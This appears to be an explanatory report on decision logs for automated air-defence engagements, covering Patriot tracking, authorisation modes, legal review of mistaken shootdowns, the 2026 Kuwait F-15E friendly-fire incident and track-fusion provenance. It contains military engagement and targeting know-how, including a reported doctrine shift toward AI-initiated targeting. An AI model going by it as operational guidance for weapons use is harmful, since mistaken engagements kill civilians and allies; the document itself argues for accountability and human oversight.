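# Decision logs for automated air-defence engagements

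## How an air-defence engagement runs and what records it leaves

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles and, where necessary, destroying them. An *engagement* is the sequence from detecting an aircraft to firing at it and assessing the result. Computers now do much of this, and some systems can launch a missile without a person pressing a button. When the target turns out to have been an airliner or a friendly fighter, investigators must establish what the system detected, how strongly the data supported the identification, which rule applied and who authorised the shot.

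A *decision log* is a time-ordered record that links inputs, assessments, rules and authorisations to one decision to fire or hold fire. What belongs in it depends on how an engagement runs.

### From detection to assessment

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying towards a site that a Patriot battery defends. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains how this mobile US Army missile system works. The battery's radar sends out pulses, some of which reflect off the aircraft, and the operators' screens show the object as a plot, a single position. The weapons computer joins successive plots into a *track*, the running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. To maintain the track, the software predicts where the object will next appear and processes only the echoes from that region, called the range gate. A track is already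 an inference, because the software treats several echoes as one object. If they came from two, the error carries into every later step.

The battery next tries to identify the aircraft. It sends a radio interrogation, known as identification friend or foe (*IFF*), which a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can't answer either. Crews therefore also consider the aircraft's course and behaviour, its appearance if they can see it, and reports from other units.

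Those reports arrive over data links, the radio channels that carry tracks and orders between computers. A Patriot crew works in an Engagement Control Station, the battery's command post. A battalion usually has six batteries, and an Information Coordination Center controls them and connects them to higher command. Newer designs spread this work across more units. *Requirements for the Command and Control of the UK's Ground-Based Air Defence*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, calls for command posts that combine tracks of varying quality from many kinds of sensor and that operate as several small, mobile cells. A battery in such a network may fire on a track built mostly from other sensors' data, and the evidence for the shot may be stored with another unit.

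If several aircraft approach at once, the crew or the computer ranks them by threat and assigns weapons. In *Air Defense Engagement Sequence Evaluation*, a study of fire units for a US joint test programme, Wallen (1984) observed that high-altitude systems already ranked targets automatically. It was less clear how the crews of manual systems chose among simultaneous targets.

Someone with *engagement authority*, the held or delegated power to order fire at a particular aircraft, must then consent. The *rules of engagement* are orders stating when and on whose authority a unit may use force. The battery launches and guides the missile, then assesses the result. This assessment is difficult. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries fired at Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9 per cent of engagements.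 In another 16 per cent, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data that placed a Patriot close to its target.

### The sequence as a state machine

Wallen's study models the fire unit as a finite state machine, which is a set of states and rules that determine which state follows under which conditions. The three states are SEARCH, in which the unit scans for aircraft; ENGAGEMENT DECISION, in which it decides whether to attack; and ENGAGEMENT, in which it tracks the target, fires and evaluates the result. Tracking has no separate state, and ranking and authorisation are part of ENGAGEMENT DECISION.

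The unit's state depends on three conditions: detection (detected or not), identification (unknown, friend or hostile) and kill (killed or not). These give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Loss of detection returns the unit to SEARCH regardless of the other two conditions, so the six combinations without detection count as one, leaving seven in total.

Wallen built the machine for computer modelling, but it also works well for logs, because a log can consist of transitions and their causes. The last column below is a synthesis that no standard prescribes. The other columns follow the model in its ordinary form, where a unit may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile.

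| From | To | Condition | What the log entry should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEARCH | ENGAGEMENT DECISION | Aircraft detected | Time, sensor, track number |
| ENGAGEMENT DECISION | Same state | Identity still unknown | Each new piece of evidence, with its time |
| ENGAGEMENT DECISION | SEARCH | Identified as friend, or detection lost | Evidence for "friend", or last known position |
| ENGAGEMENT DECISION | ENGAGEMENT | Identified as hostile | Evidence for "hostile", rule in force, source of the authorisation |
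| ENGAGEMENT | Same state | Target missed, still judged hostile | Each launch and its assessed result |
| ENGAGEMENT | ENGAGEMENT DECISION | Identity reverts to unknown | Reason for the doubt, and whether a missile was in flight |
| ENGAGEMENT | SEARCH | Killed, re-identified as friend, or detection lost | Basis for the assessment |

The causes of the transitions matter more than the transitions themselves, because a log of states alone would not distinguish the mistaken destruction of a friendly aircraft from the destruction of an enemy one. In the model, identification means the crew's perception, which may differ from the aircraft's true identity. The unit engages only what it perceives as hostile, so the combination "friend, killed" cannot occur. A friendly aircraft that the unit destroys by mistake passes through the state machine as "detected, hostile, killed", just as an enemy bomber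 would.

The same evidence can also lead to different transitions, depending on the weapon control status. US doctrine at the time had three. Weapons Hold allowed fire only in self-defence or when the defended asset was under attack. Weapons Tight allowed it against aircraft positively identified as hostile, and Weapons Free against any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. A unit facing an unidentified aircraft therefore stays in ENGAGEMENT DECISION under Weapons Tight but moves to ENGAGEMENT under Weapons Free. Without a record of the status in force at that moment, an investigator could wrongly attribute the engagement to a misreading of the radar rather than to a permissive order.

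Two of Wallen's extensions also affect records. In one, an aircraft disappears behind terrain and comes back. If the crew believe it is the same aircraft, they may keep its earlier identity without repeating every check, so the log has to mark that identity as carried over and give the time of the original identification. The other lets a fire unit accept an identification from the command network without verifying it, which Wallen considered beyond accepted doctrine for short-range units in 1984. This removes the path from ENGAGEMENT back to ENGAGEMENT DECISION, so the unit no longer reassesses the aircraft and continues until it destroys or loses it. An investigator would then want to examine the judgement of whoever sent the identification, but the battery's own log can show little more than who that was.

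### Three modes of authorisation

The model moves to ENGAGEMENT as soon as identity and control status permit. A decision log also needs to include authorisation as a condition, and the form of authorisation depends on how much the system may do by itself.

In the most restrictive mode, the computer may recommend a target, but nothing launches until a person gives the order to fire. Writers often call this having a human "in the loop". The log can record the time of the order and the name of the person who gave it.

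Under a veto arrangement, the system launches unless a person stops it. The lack of an objection therefore authorises the shot, which is awkward to record because an empty field in the log could mean that the operator agreed, was looking elsewhere or never received the alert. To distinguish these cases, the log has to show when the alert appeared, how long the operator had to respond and whether the cancel control was working.

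A system may also fire under a *standing authorisation*, in which a commander permits automatic fire in advance within stated limits, such as inside a certain area or against a certain class of missile. The human decision may come hours before the launch. The log has to identify the authorisation and show that the engagement was within each of its limits at the moment of firing.

These modes are more useful in a log than the word "autonomous". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the US military's categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also describes a lack of agreement about the term while the Pentagon is bringing AI into its weapons. The mode can also change while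 a system is running. Patriot's control station, for example, allows both manual and automated control of the interceptors. The log should therefore record the mode at each transition rather than once per shift.

The balance between the modes may be shifting. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine concerns targeting in general, so it is only indirect evidence about air defence, where short warning times already favour automatic fire.

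### Decision logs and other records

Military units produce several kinds of record, which are not interchangeable. A *sensor recording* consists of stored measurements and system data. In 1991 the Patriot system had no built-in recorder. GAO found that US commanders chose not to use portable external recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them and passed the data to the US Army.

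The Israeli data showed that the range gate had drifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running, because of a small error in how the computer converted time. GAO extrapolated that the drift would reach 50 per cent, the point at which Patriot could no longer track a Scud, after about 20 hours. The Army modified the software, but the new version did not reach Dhahran in Saudi Arabia until 26 February 1991. The day before, a battery there that had been running for more than 100 hours had failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

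No decision log would have exposed that fault, because a log of transitions would have contained at most a detection that lapsed. Sensor recordings are still needed for objects that a system misses, but they do not show why anyone made a decision. Even a perfect copy of the radar data does not show whether the operator saw a warning or which order the commander believed was in force.

An operator's *watch log* is the running list of events that a crew keeps during a shift, such as orders received, changes of alert and equipment faults. It may preserve a spoken order that no computer stored. But the crew choose what to enter, and in a fast engagement they may write it down minutes later, with times from memory.

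An *after-action report* is an account that a unit or its headquarters compiles after an event, and it can be no more reliable than the records it draws on. GAO examined two documents behind the Army project manager's claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 per cent of the Iraqi Scuds. One was a spreadsheet of launches, the units that engaged them and the results, which GAO found inconsistent with its own supporting records. The other covered only a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia and counted a Scud as destroyed unless someone had found warhead damage on the ground.

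A decision log differs from these records because the system writes it during the engagement, and each entry refers to the evidence and authority behind it. The log can refer to the sensor recording but does not replace it. Whoever writes the after-action report can start from the log rather than from memory.

### Auditability, explainability and transparency

The purpose of such a log is auditability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define the term in a report on AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks by itself. The report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. Under their definition, whatever an agent decides or does must be "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", both while the agent is running and afterwards. They were writing about commercial software, but the definition applies well to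 weapons. Reconstructing a decision means rebuilding its course from the records, including what each person was shown. Verifying it also requires grounds for trusting that the records are genuine and complete. Because the definition limits access to "authorised parties", a military system can be auditable while its logs stay secret.

Explainability concerns whether a person can get an understandable reason for a particular output. Transparency concerns how much users know about a system in general, such as its capabilities and limitations. A display that shows the crew "descending, no IFF reply" gives a reason, but the engagement can't be audited if the system stores nothing. Even if nobody can explain how a neural network classifies aircraft, an investigator can rerun the classification and check what the crew received, provided the system keeps the exact inputs, the software version and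 the output.

European law also treats logging and transparency separately. Bengio and colleagues cite Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which covers automatic logs, and Article 13, which covers transparency to those who deploy a system. Both articles apply to high-risk civilian systems, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### What is public about current practice

The nearest American equivalent is a design requirement in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (2023). It calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", in proportion to the consequences of an unintended engagement. The clause does not specify data fields, formats or retention periods. Its wording may also be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential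 memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that.

Little public information is available about the recording equipment. Later Patriot control stations carry an embedded data recorder, which removes the difficulty of 1991, but this does not establish what the recorder captures. The control station has voice radios as well as data links, so a recorder could store every radar message and still miss an order given by voice radio.

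No published standard appears to specify what an engagement decision log must contain. Armed forces and manufacturers may well have classified or contractual specifications, so the lack of a public standard is weak evidence about what particular systems record. Among proposals outside the armed forces' own rules, INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, recommends a continuous archive of system function, decision sequences and operator inputs for after-action analysis and legal review. Those categories would cover most of the transitions in the table above if "operator inputs" included cases in which an operator could have intervened but did not.

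## What legal and strategic reviews must be able to establish

People review an engagement for different reasons. A military prosecutor wants to know whether anyone broke the law. An international court may have to decide whether a state owes the victims something even if no individual was at fault. Ministers need to know, often on the same day, whose missile it was and what to tell allies and the public. These questions determine what a decision log should contain.

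### Verifying the target

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that protects civilians in war. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence", so firing a defensive missile counts as an attack.

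The Protocol does not define "feasible". The UK declared on ratifying it in 1998 that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. If a call to a civil air traffic centre takes two minutes and the aircraft will be overhead in one, the call isn't feasible. A reviewer therefore needs to know which checks the crew made, which they skipped and how long each would have taken.

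To show what other checks the crew could have made, the log needs to record the state of every source available to them as well as the checks they completed. For example, it should show whether the IFF interrogator was working and whether the link to air traffic control was up. It also needs the latest time at which a missile could still have stopped the aircraft, because that determines how long the crew had for checking. The entries should run until impact, because the duty to cancel the attack continues after launch if the crew can still destroy the missile or stop guiding it.

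Lawyers disagree about how strictly Article 57 governs fire at an aircraft in flight. The Protocol's detailed rules mainly concern warfare that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which many lawyers read as slightly less demanding than the rules for land. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, although it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. These questions affect how much checking the law requires, but a reviewer would need the same information under either reading.

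Article 57 protects civilians, so a crew that shoots down an allied fighter will usually answer under its own country's military law and rules of engagement. But the crew can't know when it fires whether an unidentified aircraft is an airliner, an ally or an enemy, so the same verification record has to serve all three cases.

### Apparent hostile intent

Rules of engagement normally let a unit defend itself before anyone has fired at it. American standing rules distinguish a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force, from hostile intent, which is the threat of imminent force. Hostile intent is an inference from behaviour, such as a steep descent towards a ship or silence after repeated warnings. The log should record the observed behaviour separately from the inference, so that a reviewer can check an entry such as "descended 3,000 metres in 40 seconds" against radar data. For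 a judgement such as "attack profile", the log has to show whether a person or the software made it.

An officer who fires in mistaken self-defence will often have a defence in criminal law if they honestly and reasonably believed that an attack was imminent. States may be held to a stricter standard. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), which concerned American attacks on Iranian oil installations, the International Court of Justice held that the necessity requirement for self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. On that view, a state can be liable for a shot that its officer reasonably thought necessary. Reviewers of the officer's conduct need to know how the aircraft appeared to the officer, and reviewers of the state's liability also need to know what the aircraft was actually doing.

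The same division affects civil aircraft. Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States adopted the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 with 269 people on board. The article preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, but has no express exception for honest mistakes about an aircraft's identity. Its effect in wartime is also disputed, because Article 89 preserves the freedom of action of states at war. Even so, the council of the UN's civil aviation agency found in 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations over Flight MH17.

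For a case under Article 3 *bis*, the log should record any information that could have shown that the aircraft was civil, such as a filed flight plan, a civil transponder code or a position on a published air route. It should also record any warnings on the international emergency frequency and any replies. Whether the state had closed its airspace matters too, although a battery's log can show only the information the battery had about that decision.

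### Judging a commander on the information available

The law judges commanders on the situation as it reasonably appeared to them. A well-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the devastation of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 but convicted him on others. It accepted that he might have misjudged the danger, but it judged his decision on the conditions as they had appeared to him. The UK and Australia set a similar standard in their declarations to Additional Protocol I. Under the British declaration, commanders have to decide on the basis of their assessment of the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time".

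Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time because the rules have to guide people before they fire, and nobody can follow a rule that depends on facts they could not have discovered. Judging by results would also punish careful officers who were unlucky and excuse careless ones who were lucky. An officer could abuse the standard by claiming not to have known something inconvenient, but the word "reasonably" limits this. A commander who had time to ask a neighbouring unit and didn't can't use the resulting ignorance as a defence.

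A log that serves this standard has to keep four things apart. No treaty or published standard sets out this division, which is a synthesis from the legal tests:

- the information that the commander could have obtained in the time available;
- the information that screens, alarms and radios presented;
- the judgement that the commander made;
- the aircraft's true identity and actions, as investigators later establish them.

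Comparing what the network held, what the screen showed and what the officer did helps to locate a fault. Suppose the network held an airliner's flight plan but no screen showed it. The officer may be blameless, and investigators should examine the software or the headquarters that failed to pass the plan on. If the screen showed the plan and the officer dismissed it, they should examine the officer's reasons and training. If no friendly unit had the plan, the battery crew may have been unable to avoid the error, although somebody may still have to explain why civil flight data never reached the military network.

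Investigators should add the aircraft's true identity as a separate, dated entry. If they changed "hostile" to "civil" in the original entry, they would erase the record of what the commander perceived, which is the basis for judging the commander under the law.

### A reasonable mistake and a lucky shot

Suppose an airliner suffers an electrical failure during a missile attack on an air base, drifts off its route and descends towards the base. The battery interrogates its transponder twice, calls the aircraft three times on the emergency frequency and asks higher command for a matching flight plan, but receives no answer to any of these. Seconds before it would be too late for a missile to stop the aircraft, the commander gives the order to fire, and everyone on board dies.

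If the log recorded only the outcome, the engagement would look like an unlawful killing of civilians. With the four items, a reviewer can see that the crew used every check there was time for, that none gave an answer, and that the commander waited almost as long as possible. That would be a strong defence against a charge under the law of war. It would not settle whether the state had breached Article 3 *bis*, or whether the commander faced the decision because someone else had unreasonably left the airspace open before the attack.

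Suppose a second battery has two minutes to decide whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft. The battery is under Weapons Tight, which allows it to fire only on aircraft positively identified as hostile. The crew never use the interrogator, and the commander orders fire on a hunch. The wreckage turns out to be an enemy bomber.

Because no civilian died in this case, there is unlikely to be a war crime to prosecute, and the unit will probably report the engagement as a success. But the commander disobeyed the control order and skipped an easy check, and would have done the same if the aircraft had been an airliner. Without a log, nobody would have much reason to investigate the decision to fire.

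If a unit keeps detailed records only after an obvious accident, it will lose the evidence of poorly justified shots that happened to hit a hostile aircraft, and of near misses in which a crew almost fired. Units should therefore preserve the records of every decision to fire or hold fire, regardless of what the aircraft turned out to be.

### Superiors and investigators

Commanders are responsible for their own orders and, under the doctrine of command responsibility, may also be responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I holds superiors responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and failed to take feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has a similar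 rule for military commanders who knew or should have known.

The doctrine of command responsibility only partly fits automated air defence. It normally requires an underlying crime, but software can't commit one, and an honest mistake usually isn't one. A commander who deploys a system despite known faults is therefore more likely to answer directly for that decision.

Reviewers will ask what superiors knew before the engagement. If a battery had misclassified two airliners as hostile in the previous week, the important evidence might be a fault report and the name of the officer who received it. A log covering only the final engagement would not include either. Each entry should record the software version and settings in use, so that an investigator can trace earlier faults in the same configuration and find out who knew of them.

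The law requires an investigation in some circumstances. Parties to the Geneva Conventions must search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious class of violation. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders who learn of a breach to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Human rights law goes further in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights has read the right to life as requiring a prompt, independent investigation that can establish whether the use of force was justified and who was responsible. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court found that Germany had adequately investigated an air strike ordered by a German colonel in Afghanistan.

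None of these rules expressly requires a state to install a decision log. They arguably imply such a duty, because a state that fires automated weapons without keeping records has made a proper investigation impossible in advance. However, the court requires reasonable steps to *secure* evidence, which more naturally means protecting existing evidence than creating more. The argument for an implied duty is stronger for a new system, whose designers can add recording cheaply, than for an old one. No court appears to have ruled that the absence of such a log is in itself a breach.

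Legal reviewers need names, orders and times that are reliable enough to use as evidence. Many military inquiries have a different aim from a prosecution. A safety investigation, for instance, looks for causes without assigning blame.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Governments have to act long before a legal inquiry finishes. They may have to deny an enemy's claim, reassure an ally or apologise. The loss of three American fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 shows how little they may be able to say in public.

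CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, published the first official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), on 2 March. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. According to CENTCOM, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15E Strike Eagles during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and the cause was under investigation.

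"Air defences" could mean a missile battery on the ground or a fighter aircraft, and most readers would probably have thought of a battery. On 3 March, however, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, and fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested that the shots came from behind, probably from heat-seeking missiles with small warheads.

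The Wall Street Journal added details from people familiar with preliminary information. According to Ryan's summary in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* gives much the same account. Both articles draw on the Journal and the magazine, so they do not independently confirm it.

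Iran's version changed. On the morning of the shootdown, its state news agency cited local sources as saying that an F-15 had been shot down in Kuwait, according to an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle's *LIVE* (2026). NDTV wrote that Iran had claimed the shootdown for itself. By June, Iranian state television was broadcasting a claim that Iran had indirectly caused the shootdown. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes an interview on 17 June with three men whose faces were obscured. They said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 15 metres to bomb Camp Buehring, an American base in northern Kuwait, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15s.

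This claim is weak evidence. The men had an obvious interest in telling the story, and the part about a Kuwaiti fighter had been in the press since March. It is possible, since CENTCOM's first statement also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. Whether it is true matters to a review, because a pilot who has just heard of enemy jets at low level has more reason to suspect an unknown jet than one who is looking for slow drones.

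The times in the log could test the claim. CENTCOM put the loss at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern Time on 1 March, which was 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. The Iranian pilots said they carried out their raid on the second day of the war, which was 1 March local time. If the raid took place the day before the shootdown, it could hardly have caused a moment's confusion the next morning. But Binnie dated the shootdown to 1 March, so the discrepancy may only reflect time zones. Synchronised radar tracks and radio recordings from the morning of the shootdown could establish whether F-5s were there.

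They would also help to separate this incident from others. In the same week, Iran claimed to have shot down another F-15E, and US Central Command denied it (IntelliNews, *CENTCOM denies Iran's claim it shot down F-15E Strike Eagle*). A spokesman who knows only the type of aircraft can easily link a claim to the wrong loss.

No published findings explain the shootdown. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses based on the March statement and gives no cause. It cites a 14 September report by the Pentagon's inspector general, but that report covers losses between April and June. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), an article on a Brazilian aviation site, says that experts' study of images suggested an F/A-18 missile had hit at least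 one of the jets. It also says that the reasons for the misidentification remained unclear.

The US Navy took almost a year to publish its investigation of USS Gettysburg. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) linked that incident to rushed training and failed equipment. Seven months without findings therefore doesn't prove concealment, but delay does make reviewers rely more on records, because witnesses forget and may become unavailable. One of the pilots shot down over Kuwait was shot down again over Iran about a month later, according to sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

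Almost all the legal questions remain open. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot interrogated them or what reply the cockpit showed. It is also not known which rules applied or whether a ground controller authorised the shots. The former pilot quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that even switched-off transponders would have been "not a basis to engage" without some sign of hostile intent. If Kuwait's rules also required such a sign, the Kuwaiti pilot would need to point to one. But the rules may have been more permissive that morning, a day after an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

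For the two governments, the shared cause matters more than the pilot's name. Wrong transponder codes, a controller's mistaken order and a pilot's failure to check would each need a different remedy, and American crews have to fly through Kuwaiti airspace in the meantime. CENTCOM blamed Kuwait's defences and thanked its forces in the same statement. Kuwait's military said only that "joint technical measures were taken". Neither side is likely to hold the whole record, since American aircraft may have stored what their transponders sent while Kuwaiti systems stored what the shooter received. Allies therefore need logs with common times and track numbers, and an agreement to exchange them after an accident.

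The most urgent question is who fired. On the day of the loss, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it "was not from hostile enemy fire". The United States and Iran were at war, so a wrong answer would probably have changed little. In a crisis short of war, believing for a few hours that the adversary had fired could lead to retaliation. A good log would let a unit extract the launching unit, weapon, target track, time and position within minutes, while investigators work through the rest.

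An early and accurate log extract also makes an apology credible. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down Flight PS752, which made people more suspicious of its later explanations. Compensation needs less proof, because a state can pay families *ex gratia* (without accepting legal liability), as the United States did after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The government must still be sure that the missile was its own.

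### Binding duties and policies on military AI

The legal duties above bind states that are party to the treaties, and those that have become customary law bind all states. Policies on military AI cover traceability in more detail but have less force. A defence ministry's directive binds its own staff, and the ministry can amend it. Statements of principle are usually not binding.

In the United States, the main text is still Directive 3000.09. It requires auditable technology and designs that preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a system uses force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment, which covers many air-defence weapons. Exempt systems do not need the senior review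 but must still meet the directive's general design requirements. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for a revision. That period ended on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public.

Calls for audit trails predate the current directive. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) recommended them in work for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which could only make recommendations to Congress and the president. The paper noted that agencies struggled to turn high-level principles into concrete actions, and it described its recommended practices as "a floor, rather than a ceiling". The Pentagon had adopted "traceable" as one of five ethical principles for AI in 2020, but that principle mainly concerns how developers build and document a system. A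 manufacturer could satisfy it with thorough design files and still supply a weapon that keeps no record of who approved a shot.

NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use include "explainability and traceability" and call for AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent. NATO and its members decide how to meet them. The UK's 2022 policy calls for clear human responsibility and for systems that the relevant people can understand. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, turns such aims into internal requirements for governance and assurance. Unlike the NATO principles, it binds the ministry, but it is a general AI policy and doesn't specify engagement records.

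Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, reported that Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for its defence organisation. Its defence science agency had, however, published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report with practical tools. Traceability is one of the report's five main topics and covers how an AI system's actions are recorded, but the forces had no obligation to follow the report. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does oblige Australia to review new weapons, but the required test is whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A weapon with no decision log could therefore pass, although reviewers could treat missing records as a reason to restrict how the forces use it.

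The UN talks have produced no binding rule on records either. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its current mandate is to draft elements of a possible instrument, by consensus, in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. In 2019 the group agreed, as guiding principles, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and that states must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of command, but it did not specify what evidence a state must keep to show which human decided. Even if the conference backs treaty negotiations, states would still have to agree on a text and ratify it before it bound any of them.

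## Recording what each sensor contributed and what the crew was told

Reviewers have to establish what information a commander had. Most of that information reaches the command post as tracks, which may combine data from several ships or vehicles. If the log contains only the finished track, an investigator may be able to tell that it was wrong but not which sensor, operator or piece of software caused the error.

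### How detections become a track

When a detection arrives, tracking software decides which existing track, if any, the detection belongs to (*association*) and combines the new measurement with its existing estimate (*fusion*).

In a simplified example that uses only distance, the software predicts that an aircraft will be 40 km away, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 300 metres. The radar, which has a standard deviation of 400 metres, detects something at 40.6 km. If the two errors are independent, the difference between prediction and detection has a standard deviation of √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres. The actual difference is 600 metres, or 1.2 standard deviations. Software that accepts anything within three standard deviations would attach this detection to the track. It would reject a detection 2 km from the prediction and might open a second track for it.

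The software then moves its estimate part of the way towards the detection. In a Kalman filter, the usual method, the weight on the new measurement is

300² / (300² + 400²) = 0.36.

The estimate therefore moves 216 metres, and its standard deviation falls from 300 to 240 metres.

Another ship might receive the same measurement over a data link and send it back under its own name. If the software treats it as new, it moves the estimate further, to 318 metres from the original prediction. It also calculates a smaller standard deviation, 206 metres, when the true figure has risen to about 255 metres because the estimate now gives one detection too much weight.

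Engineers can prevent this by tagging data with its origin, making one unit responsible for reporting each track, or using fusion methods that allow for unknown overlap but give a less precise result. Labels such as "hostile" are harder to protect because people copy them. If one ship calls an aircraft hostile and two others adopt the label, a commander may believe that three ships agree. Whatever numerical weight the identification deserves, the log must first show that all three labels came from one observation.

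Association can also fail when two aircraft cross or fly close together, because a detection from one may fit the other's track. The tracks can swap, and an airliner may then carry the identity that the crew gave to a fighter. IFF adds to the difficulty because replies come through a separate receiver, and a person or the system has to decide which track each reply belongs to.

### What provenance requires

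*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of information came from and of each step that altered it. The list below is compiled from the ways tracking can fail.

| Item | What to record | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The sensor and unit that first produced the data, as well as any unit that relayed it | One observation looks like several |
| Time | When the sensor took the measurement and when it reached the screen | Old data look current |
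| Measurement | The value before fusion, with its stated error | Nobody can recalculate the track |
| Association decision | Which track received the data, whether software or a person chose it, and which other tracks would have fitted | One aircraft's reply identifies another |
| Weight | How far the data changed the position or identity | A faint indication looks decisive |
| Sensor health | Faults, settings and reduced coverage at that moment | A broken receiver looks like a silent aircraft |
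| Conflicting or missing data | Data that the software or crew rejected, and sources that returned nothing | The evidence looks unanimous |

The log can refer to the sensor recording for the raw measurements if the recording survives and uses the same clock. Missing data need more care than they usually get, because an entry such as "No radio emissions detected" means little unless the log also shows whether the receiver could have detected emissions from an aircraft in that position.

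### Measured, displayed, reported aloud and believed

Provenance of this kind covers what happens inside the computers. The information then passes through people, and a log has to separate four layers:

- **Measured:** the values that the sensors and computers held.
- **Displayed:** what a particular console showed a particular person, including the track they had selected and the scale of the map.
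- **Reported aloud:** what people said over radios and intercoms or across the room.
- **Believed:** what each person took to be true.

Under the legal tests for commanders, screens, alarms and radios all count together as the information presented to the officer. Investigators have to separate them to find the cause of a mistake, because an operator can read out a correct screen wrongly. No equipment records what people believed, so investigators infer it from what those people said and did at the time and from their later testimony, which is the weakest of these sources.

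The layers also feed back into each other. When an operator types a spoken identification into the system, it becomes a label on the screen, and someone who sees it later could easily mistake it for sensor output.

### The evidence from USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board, about 290 people. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civil airfield. The missile hit the airliner just over seven minutes after the ship first detected it.

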